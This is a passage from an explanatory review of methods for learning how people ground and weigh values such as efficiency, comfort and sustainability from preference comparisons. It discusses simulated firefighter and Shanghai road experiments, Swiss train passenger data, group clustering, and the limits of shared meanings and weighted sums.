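Two labels are enough to determine the passenger's whole function. She gives X over Y a label of 0.646, which corresponds to a gap of 0.6. X and Y differ only by 30 minutes, so each extra minute subtracts 0.02. She gives X over Z a label of 0.690, which corresponds to a gap of 0.8. Z is 20 minutes shorter than X, which adds 0.4, so its two changes must subtract 1.2, or 0.6 each.

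The general proof works the same way. Comparing $p + 1$ well-chosen trajectories gives $p$ independent gaps, which is enough to solve for $p$ unknown weights. "Well-chosen" means that no comparison repeats information from the others. For instance, if none of the three trips had involved a change, the weight on changes would have remained unknown.

The function also has no leftover constant, because a weighted sum scores a trajectory at zero when all its features are zero. This zero point is built into the model, so it does not show that the passenger would call such a trip neutral.

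The researchers point out that people usually don't know in advance whether a value is a weighted sum of the recorded features, or which trajectories to choose. They therefore expect to need far more than $p + 1$ comparisons, and they used thousands in their tests.

### Two tests in simulation

The firefighter simulation was the harder test. Its scores depend on both the action and the situation, as these examples from the researchers' rules show.

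| Action | Situation | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the fire | The fire is burning | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Prepare equipment | It is not ready | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Prepare equipment | It is already ready | −1 | −1 |
| Update knowledge of the building | Knowledge is poor | 1 | −0.5 |

There are 1,200 possible states and seven actions. For each value, the algorithm had 10,000 labelled pairs and a network with three hidden layers. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

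The next table breaks down the earlier accuracy test on 1,000 random pairs of trajectories by the weights the researchers gave the two values.

| Weight on professionalism | Weight on proximity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.987 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.987 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.992 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.991 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.995 |

The algorithm recovered scores that work under a range of priorities. The individual step scores were less accurate but still reasonably close to the true ones. The random pairs were also fairly easy to rank, since few had gaps small enough for the tolerance band to matter. An agent choosing among several good plans would more often have to compare plans with similar scores.

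The network's design also prevented a constant shift in the step scores. Every firefighter trajectory has 50 steps, so adding 0.1 to each step score would add 5 to every total and leave all the labels unchanged. The error would appear only in comparisons between trajectories of different lengths, because a 50-step trajectory would gain 5 points and a 10-step one only 1. The researchers limited the network's output to the range from −1 to 1, which the true scores already fill, so any such shift would push some scores outside the range. With a real value, nobody would know the correct range beforehand.

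The Shanghai simulation, which the paper calls Roadworld, used 7,000 labelled pairs per value from a pool of 2,500 trajectories. Accuracy was 1.000 for all ten sets of weights. But the task was very easy, because the network's three inputs were the negatives of fuel use, comfort cost and travel time, each exactly the true score for one of the values. To learn sustainability, the network only had to put all its weight on the fuel input. The three weights also had to add up to 1, which fixed the scale in advance.

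A program computed all these labels without noise, so the tests show that the algorithm can recover a scale, but not that people can supply such labels.

They also can't show whether the scores describe the value well. According to the paper, evacuating people is less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building, but the printed rule subtracts 0.1 when the firefighter's knowledge is good. An algorithm that learned this rule perfectly would reproduce the mistake and still score 100%.

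### Noisy labels

Errors in labels can build up along a chain of comparisons. If each inferred gap has a typical error of 0.5, and the errors are independent, the total gap across a chain of 16 comparisons has a typical error of 2. More comparisons between the same entities would reduce this error. A network that gives similar steps similar scores also reduces it, because it averages over many labels.

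Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, studied noisy graded answers from simulated and real people. A person watches two robot trajectories and moves a slider between −1 and 1 to show which is better and by how much. The researchers assume that the slider position is proportional to the difference in reward, up to a threshold at which the person moves the slider all the way to one end. This threshold varies between people, so the algorithm estimates it together with the reward. The model then adds random noise and rounds the answer to the nearest available position.

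Estimating each person's end point is a useful way to account for differences in how people use the scale. However, the method learns a single reward for overall preference, so it doesn't have to compare units across values. If a researcher applied it to comfort and efficiency separately, each value would have its own end point, and the answers wouldn't show how the two end points compare.

Without noise, a slider answer between the two ends gives the exact size of one difference relative to the person's end point, while a plain choice shows only which side is ahead. Wilde and colleagues prove that, with the same questions and no noise, the worst possible error with a slider is never greater than with plain choices.

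They then simulated a driving task with ten features and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows how closely the estimated weights matched the true ones after 20 questions, where 1 means the two sets of weights have exactly the same proportions.

| How the algorithm chose questions | Three answers (first, second, about equal) | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative pair | 0.79 | 0.90 |
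| Pair with the most to lose from a wrong guess | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| At random | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures, but the slider did best by those too. At a noise level of 0.3, all the methods did worse. The slider still did best on this measure, although it hardly improved predictions of new answers.

Real people appear to be noisier than that. In a pilot study with three participants, a noise level of 0.35, or 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1, fitted the answers best. If Bradley–Terry labels had errors of that size, the highway's label of 0.69 would often come out as low as 0.51 or as high as 0.86. The inferred gap could then be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.86, when the true gap is 0.8. The researchers suspect the noise estimate is this high because their model of how people use the slider is inaccurate.

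In the two main studies, 18 and then 14 people taught a robot how to serve a drink by answering ten questions for each method. The slider had 21 positions. Each model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to ten further slider answers, so scores closer to zero are better. With random questions, the slider model scored −36.2 and the three-answer model −51.2. With informative questions in the second study, the scores were −28.8 and −46.0.

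Both differences were statistically significant, and the slider still scored higher when the researchers included three-answer questions in the test. But if the scores use natural logarithms, giving all 21 positions equal probability would score −30.4, only slightly worse than the best model. The slider's advantage therefore shows that graded answers contain useful information, but not that ten of them are enough to recover an accurate scale.

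Participants also rated the robot's final behaviour about equally with both methods, and they found the three-answer questions easier. The researchers suggest that the task was simple enough for both methods to find good behaviour. Predicting how strongly someone prefers one mediocre trajectory to another requires more accuracy than choosing one good trajectory, and it depends more on the scale.

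### Coarse labels

Even a few grades can be enough to tell the two groundings apart. In the three-entity example, suppose the agent rounds every label to 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0. On value 2, the label for B over C becomes 0.75 under the first grounding and 0.5 under the second. The rounded labels from the first grounding still allow weights that fit the overall ranking, while those from the second still do not. Rounding does lose some precision, because the exact scores in the first grounding require the weight on value 1 to be between 0.5 and 0.7, but the rounded ones allow anything from 0.5 up to 1.

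With only three labels, the result depends heavily on the algorithm's other assumptions. In their 2026 paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used labels of 1, 0.5 and 0, which they softened to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 during training to prevent overfitting. The programmer's choice of number then partly determines the scale, as with the soft labels for grades, because a label of 0.9 stands for a gap of 2.20 whether the agent saw a small difference or a large one.

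This method would fail on the three entities if the algorithm fitted a free score to each entity from the value labels alone. Nothing in the labels distinguishes the gap above C from the gap below it, so the best fit puts C midway between A and B on both values. C's total then always lies between the other two, so no weights can put C last.

The society simulations had two advantages over this example. First, the network scored thousands of trajectories from shared features, and Kaufmann's team found that a smooth model can learn something about the size of gaps from order alone. Second, the algorithm also used the agents' overall preferences, which contain information about trade-offs.

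To compare the programs trained with and without fresh questions, the researchers measured the range of trade-offs that at least one program could match or beat. In a smaller version of the firefighter simulation, the programs trained with fresh questions covered 96% of the range covered by programs trained on the true scores. In the car simulation, they covered 95%.

The programs trained only on fixed data covered 0% and 39%, even though the firefighter scores behind them matched most of the agents' judgements on each value. Scores can therefore agree with most judgements about order and still be useless for choosing actions. In the successful runs, coarse labels produced a usable scale, but those runs used far more answers than a realistic survey could collect.

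## From judgements on single values to an agent's priorities

With a score for every route on every value, a researcher can use an agent's overall choices to estimate how much each value matters to her. Each choice rules out some weights. In the two-route example, the city route leads by 0.3 on efficiency and trails by 0.8 on sustainability. If $w$ is the traveller's weight on efficiency and $1 - w$ her weight on sustainability, she prefers the city route when

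$$0.3w > 0.8(1 - w)$$

This is true when $w$ is above 0.73, so a traveller who takes the highway has a weight below 0.73. If on another day she picks a route that leads by 0.6 on efficiency and trails by 0.5 on sustainability, her weight must be above 0.45. Efficiency counts double in the example, so the true weight is 0.67. More choices would narrow the range around it.

A pair narrows the range of possible weights only if the values favour different options. If one trip is both faster and more fuel-efficient, every traveller with positive weights picks it. If faster trips always saved fuel in the same proportion, all weights would predict the same choices, so no amount of data could distinguish a traveller who cares only about speed from one who cares only about fuel.

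### Learning weights from behaviour

In their 2026 paper on single agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues estimate the weights with inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights and predicts how an agent with those weights would travel. If the predicted trips burn more fuel than the real ones, the algorithm raises the weight on sustainability. If they take longer, it raises the weight on efficiency. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps, after which the predicted trips ideally match the real ones.

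The researchers simulated the agents and chose their weights. The algorithm also had access to each agent's complete decision rule rather than a limited sample of trips, which made the task easier than it would be with real drivers.

In the firefighter simulation, the algorithm recovered every weight to within 0.002, even though the learned alignment scores it used contained some errors. For example, for an agent with weights of 0.2 on professionalism and 0.8 on proximity, it found 0.201 and 0.800.

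The results in Roadworld, the simulation of Shanghai's streets, were less accurate. The table gives six of the ten cases, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. The last column shows how often the learned model ranked two random trajectories in the same order as the agent.

| True weights | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
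| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

The agent in the top row gives sustainability no weight, but the model assigns it 15%. The learned weights still reproduced the agents' routes, except in choices between equally good ones. The researchers attribute this to the correlation between values. Faster roads in this simulation also use less fuel, so weight can move from efficiency to sustainability without changing which route is best.

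Correlation is probably only part of the explanation, because the weight on comfort also rose in the top row, from 0.33 to 0.405, and comfort conflicts with speed in this simulation. Another likely reason is that the Roadworld agents always took the best route. A range of weights can make the same route best, and once the routes match, the algorithm has no error to correct. The simulated firefighters sometimes took worse actions, but the worse an action was, the less often they took it, so even a small change in their weights changed how often they took each action.

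The wrong weights matter when the usual correlation no longer holds. Suppose a new road saves a lot of fuel but is slightly slower, so it scores 1 higher than the old road on sustainability, 0.2 lower on efficiency and the same on comfort. With the true weights in the top row, its total is 0.13 below the old road's. With the learned weights, its total is 0.06 above, so the model would recommend the new road even though the agent prefers the old one.

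### Measuring the fit of a group

A survey rarely asks each person enough questions to estimate their weights accurately, while a single set of weights for everyone hides real differences. In their 2025 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore assume that all agents share one grounding but fall into a few groups, each with its own value system. They judge the result by three measures.

As before, the *coherence* of the grounding for a value is the share of comparisons on that value that the learned scores reproduce, averaged over agents. The coherence of the whole grounding is the average over values.

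*Representativeness* measures the value systems in the same way, using overall preferences. If $J$ is the set of agents and $d_j$ is the share of agent $j$'s overall comparisons that her group's value system gets wrong, then

$$\text{representativeness} = 1 - \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} d_j$$

*Conciseness* measures how different the two most similar groups are. It is the fraction of the agents' pairs on which those groups' value systems give different answers. If three value systems differ from each other on 60%, 50% and 10% of the pairs, conciseness is 0.10, because two of the groups are nearly duplicates.

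Adding groups usually raises representativeness and lowers conciseness. To balance the two, the 2025 paper maximizes a version of the *Dunn index*, which is conciseness divided by one minus representativeness. The 2026 paper on societies minimizes the ratio of one minus representativeness to one plus conciseness. The choice of formula can change the number of groups, as this invented example shows.

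| Solution | Representativeness | Conciseness | 2025 index (higher is better) | 2026 index (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 0.82 | 0.55 | 3.06 | 0.116 |
| Four groups | 0.88 | 0.30 | 2.50 | 0.092 |

The number of groups that scores best is two under the 2025 index and four under the 2026 index. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose the newer formula partly to prioritise representativeness. Neither index can establish how many groups a society really has.

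### Sorting agents into groups

The 2025 algorithm does not know in advance who belongs together. It alternates between sorting the agents and fitting the models, a standard approach called *expectation-maximization*:

1. Set up a grounding network and a set of weights for each group, up to a maximum number of groups.
2. Assign each agent to the group whose value system best reproduces her overall choices.
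3. Adjust the grounding and the weights to fit the choices of each group's members better, while pushing apart the two most similar value systems.
4. If the coherence of a value is below the best level so far, increase the penalty for errors on that value.
5. Return to step 2.

This procedure can get stuck in a poor solution. An outer loop therefore keeps several solutions in memory and occasionally alters one at random, for example by deleting a group and distributing its members among the other groups.

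Because step 3 deliberately separates the groups, their weights may come out more extreme than their members' choices alone would suggest.

The penalty in step 4 gives the value labels priority over the choices. Let $L_{VS}$ be the loss on the overall choices, minus a term that rewards separation between groups. Let $L_v$ be the loss on the labels for value $v$, and $\lambda_v$ the size of the penalty. Training should minimize

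$$L_{VS} + \sum_v \lambda_v L_v$$

Both the 2025 paper and the 2026 paper on societies print a minus sign in place of the plus, which would reward errors on the value labels. Suppose two groundings fit the choices equally well, with $L_{VS}$ at 0.4, but one has a loss of 0.1 on a value and the other 0.6. With a penalty of 2, the correct totals are 0.6 and 1.6, so the more accurate grounding has the lower total and is chosen. The minus sign changes the totals to 0.2 and −0.8, so the less accurate one is chosen instead. The high coherence in the experiments suggests that the software uses the correct sign.

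### The Swiss train passengers

The 2025 paper tests the method on data that Vrtic and Axhausen collected for a study of tilting trains in Switzerland. In that study, 388 people each stated nine times which of two train trips they preferred, making 3,492 choices in total. The trips differed in travel time, price, number of changes and the interval between trains. Every recorded answer favours one of the trips, so the data contain no ties.

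The passengers supplied only these overall choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues computed the labels for three values from the trips' features. They labelled the shorter trip as more time-efficient and the cheaper one as more cost-efficient, and they used the earlier rule on changes and intervals for comfort.

Averaged over ten runs, one value system reproduced 80.7% of the choices, two reproduced 81.5% and three reproduced 84.5%. Each passenger made nine choices, so three value systems reproduced about a third of a choice more per passenger than one did.

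The algorithm could not determine the right number of groups, because it always used as many as the researchers allowed, up to twelve. An extra group nearly always gains some members, since the assignment step moves a passenger even if the new group fits her only slightly better. Two groups scored best on the researchers' own index, but the researchers preferred three because two barely improved on one.

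The next table describes the three groups. The last two columns show the share of passengers travelling for business or shopping.

| Group | Passengers | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Choices reproduced | Business | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |
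| Everyone | 388 | | 84.5% | 9% | 8% |

The groups are clearly different. Conciseness was 0.429, so even the two most similar value systems disagreed on 43% of the choices. (The paper's text gives 46.1%, but only 0.429 matches the Dunn index of 2.77 in its table.)

The travel purposes are the best evidence that the groups reflect something real, because the algorithm never used them. Over half of the business travellers, about 20 people, were in the time group. The cost group had more shoppers than average, a lower average income and less access to cars, all of which fit a concern with price. But it included only about six shoppers, and the paper reports no significance tests.

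The improvement from 80.7% to 84.5% is weaker evidence. The paper does not report a test on unseen choices, and the algorithm assigned each passenger to a group using the same nine answers it then tried to reproduce. Assigning passengers this way raises the fit even when there are no real groups. If every passenger had answered by tossing a coin, a single value system would match 50% of the answers on average, but assigning each passenger to the best-fitting of three unrelated value systems would match 64%. Real answers are less random than that, so the effect here is probably smaller.

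It is also doubtful that two-thirds of the passengers cared almost exclusively about comfort. As noted earlier, the comfort scores were unconstrained for 28% of the pairs. The grounding network also received travel time and price, so when a passenger chose the cheaper trip in one of these pairs, training could raise that trip's comfort score. Nothing forced the three values onto a common scale either, so a weight of 0.92 partly depends on the units of the comfort scores.

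Comfort still mattered to many passengers. If the single value system followed the comfort score alone and matched every choice in the unconstrained pairs, it would need to match 73% of the remaining choices to reach 80.7% overall. On that assumption, passengers must have picked the more comfortable trip in at least 73% of the pairs where the rule specified one.

### The price of using values

The researchers compared these models with several alternatives.

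| Model | Choices reproduced | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Three value systems | 84.5% | 100% |
| One value system | 80.7% | 100% |
| One value system, grounding fitted first and weights second | 75.0% | 100% |
| One value system, without increases in the penalty | 89.5% | 64–95%, depending on the value |
| No values | 96.4% | About 50% or lower on every value |

The bottom model is an ordinary reward model, trained on everyone's choices as if they came from a single person. It fits the choices best, but its internal scores match the value labels no better than guessing. The researchers conclude that the passengers' choices are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values, and that their method produces a somewhat less accurate model that people can interpret.

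The gap between 96.4% and 80.7% may exaggerate this loss of accuracy. The network has more than 2,500 adjustable parameters for 3,492 choices, so it could have memorised many of the answers. Testing both models on unseen choices would show how much using the values reduces accuracy.

The three-group results may also understate what groups can achieve. When the penalty was not increased, three value systems reproduced 86.4% of the choices, compared with 89.5% for one. Three groups should be able to fit at least as well as one, since they could all use the same weights. The difference probably comes from training, because the one-group model was trained for 5,000 steps and each multi-group solution for about 1,000.

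### Groups in simulated societies

The 2026 paper on societies extends the method to agents who take a sequence of actions. The new algorithm learns a grounding and a set of groups, and also how to act on each group's priorities. It first uses fixed comparisons, until coherence and representativeness both reach 85%. It then repeatedly tries out actions, asks randomly chosen agents about the resulting trajectories, re-sorts the agents and refits the models. It merges two groups if none of their weights differ by more than 0.05.

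All the agents were simulated. The firefighter simulation had 15 agents with five different value systems, and the car simulation had 28 agents with 14 value systems. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared the new algorithm with their 2025 method, which learned only from fixed data, and with a 2024 algorithm by Mu, Luan and Jia. Like the new algorithm, the 2024 one asks fresh questions, but it does not form groups, so the researchers gave it a list of evenly spaced weights and assigned each agent to the best match.

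The table shows the worst-case loss, which is the largest amount by which the learned behaviour could fall short of the best known behaviour, judged by any agent's own standards.

| Simulation and measure | 2025 method | Mu, Luan and Jia | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, representativeness | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.968 |
| Firefighters, average coherence | 0.859 | 0.892 | 0.959 |
| Firefighters, conciseness | 0.163 | 0.067 | 0.049 |
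| Firefighters, groups found | 2 | 2–4 | 4–5 |
| Firefighters, largest loss | 46.7 | 1.24 | 0.17 |
| Car, representativeness | 0.771 | 0.890 | 0.908 |
| Car, average coherence | 0.695 | 0.761 | 0.839 |
| Car, conciseness | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| Car, groups found | 1–5 | 5–9 | 4–6 |
| Car, largest loss | 18.6 | 1.78 | 1.52 |

The new algorithm had the best representativeness, coherence and loss in both simulations. Its lead over Mu's algorithm was large in the firefighter simulation but small in the car simulation, except on coherence. Mu's algorithm covered slightly more of the possible trade-offs between values in the car simulation (97% against 95%), but far fewer in the firefighter simulation (77% against 96%).

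Some of the new algorithm's advantage may come from having more data. According to the paper's settings, it received about 4 million answers in the firefighter simulation, while Mu's algorithm received about 1.5 million. But Mu's questions are the harder kind described earlier, about preferences under arbitrary weights.

The 2025 method has the highest conciseness, but this is not a strength here because the method found only two groups of firefighters when there were five value systems, and two groups can easily be far apart. If people in a society have similar but distinct priorities, an accurate description of that society has low conciseness.

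The new algorithm also has weaknesses. It sometimes found two groups whose different preferences led to identical behaviour. In the firefighter simulation, only 47% of the groups' weights led to behaviour exactly on the best trade-off curve, although most of the rest came close.

### Do people share the meaning of a value?

All of these methods assume that agents mean roughly the same thing by each value and differ mainly in their priorities. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that comparing people requires this shared meaning. Suppose Ana's weight on comfort is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.3. We can conclude that Ana cares more about comfort only if "comfort" means the same thing in both models. They also state that many domains, such as medicine, have a near-consensus on what values mean.

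Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, take the opposite view, arguing that a value system must include a person's own interpretation of each value. Their example is respect at a funeral, which calls for black clothes in Western cultures and white ones in Asian cultures. A shared grounding would make one of these groups look disrespectful, or as if it cared little about respect.

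They illustrate such differences with the European Values Study, a large survey. For each country, they use religious citizens' opinions on divorce to represent how divorce relates to the value of religiosity, on a scale from −1 to 1. Denmark scores 0.53 and Georgia −0.50. This is indirect evidence of different meanings, because the survey asked whether divorce can be justified, not whether it is compatible with religion. A religious Dane might think that divorce goes against her faith but that other considerations justify it.

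If meanings do differ, a researcher who wants one grounding has to choose a compromise. Lera-Leri and colleagues show that this choice is an ethical one. They minimize the distance between the compromise and everyone's views, with a parameter that controls how much large disagreements count. When the 12 countries whose figures they list are counted equally, divorce scores 0.20 in the majority-oriented version, 0.12 with a plain average, and about 0.02 in the most egalitarian version, which minimizes the largest disagreement.

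Coherence does not protect minorities in this way, because it is an average over agents. If every pair contrasts a slow road with a fast one, and 80% of drivers find the slow road more comfortable while 20% find the fast one more comfortable, a grounding that follows the majority has a coherence of 80%. The model gets comfort backwards for a fifth of the drivers despite this fairly good figure. Reporting coherence for each agent separately would reveal the problem.

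None of the experiments tests the assumption that people share meanings. In the Swiss study, one rule produced the value labels for all passengers, so a coherence of 100% shows only that the network learned the rule. In the simulations, all agents had the same true scores. In their 2025 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies, and they suggest learning separate groundings for different agents in future work.

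### Giving each person a separate grounding

Lera-Leri and colleagues describe a method that already does a simple version of this. In 2020, residents of a Dutch municipality divided 100 points among six options for energy policy and explained their choices. Researchers first decided which of five values were relevant to each option. A program then adjusted these links for each resident. For example, if someone supported energy storage for the sake of cooperation, the program linked cooperation to storage for that resident, even though the researchers had not.

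The importance of a value to a resident is the total number of points that the resident gave to the options linked to it. In one example, a resident gives six options 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points. Cost-effectiveness is linked to all four options that received points, so it scores 100. Protecting nature is linked to the same options except the third, so it scores 90.

The ranking depends heavily on the initial links. The researchers linked cost-effectiveness to all six options, so it scores 100 for every resident unless the program removes a link. A resident who never thought about cost could therefore appear to rank it first. The method also records whether a value is relevant to an option, but not how far the option realises it. Graded comparisons would supply this information, but each resident would have to answer many more questions.

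### Can priorities be a weighted sum?

The other major assumption is that an agent adds up the values with fixed weights, which rules out some reasonable preferences. Suppose option A scores 1 on efficiency and 0 on sustainability, option B scores 0 and 1, and option C scores 0.4 on both. Someone who wants a balance might choose C. But with weights that add up to 1, C always totals 0.4 and at least one of A and B totals 0.5 or more, so no weights put C first, just as none could put the middle entity last in the earlier three-entity example. A weighted sum also assigns a total to options that leave a person conflicted.

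The simulations cannot show how common such preferences are, because the researchers built every agent to use a weighted sum of the values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that weights are easy to interpret and let a large gain on one value make up for a small loss on another. A neural network could combine the values in more complex ways, but users could no longer read off an agent's priorities.

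They also acknowledge that weights may depend on context. A driver might generally favour efficiency but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. They propose learning a separate set of weights for each context, with explicit rules for when each set applies. This would keep the model readable, but each added context requires more data.

The Swiss groups may also depend on context. Each passenger had only one trip purpose in the data, so the study can't show whether business travellers care more about time in general or would care more about price when shopping. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same passengers about several kinds of trip. If priorities do change with the trip, a recommendation system that permanently placed someone in the time group could serve her badly when she goes shopping at the weekend.

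With plain labels, training can stretch or shrink the gaps between scores on each value until a weighted sum fits people's choices. For example, if passengers mind one hour-long delay far more than six ten-minute delays, the time scores can reflect that. But this flexibility can also hide cases where the weighted-sum assumption fails.

Exact graded labels on a common scale would remove this freedom and leave only the weights to adjust. If no set of weights then fit a person's consistent choices, either the weighted sum would be the wrong model for that person or the list of values would be incomplete.
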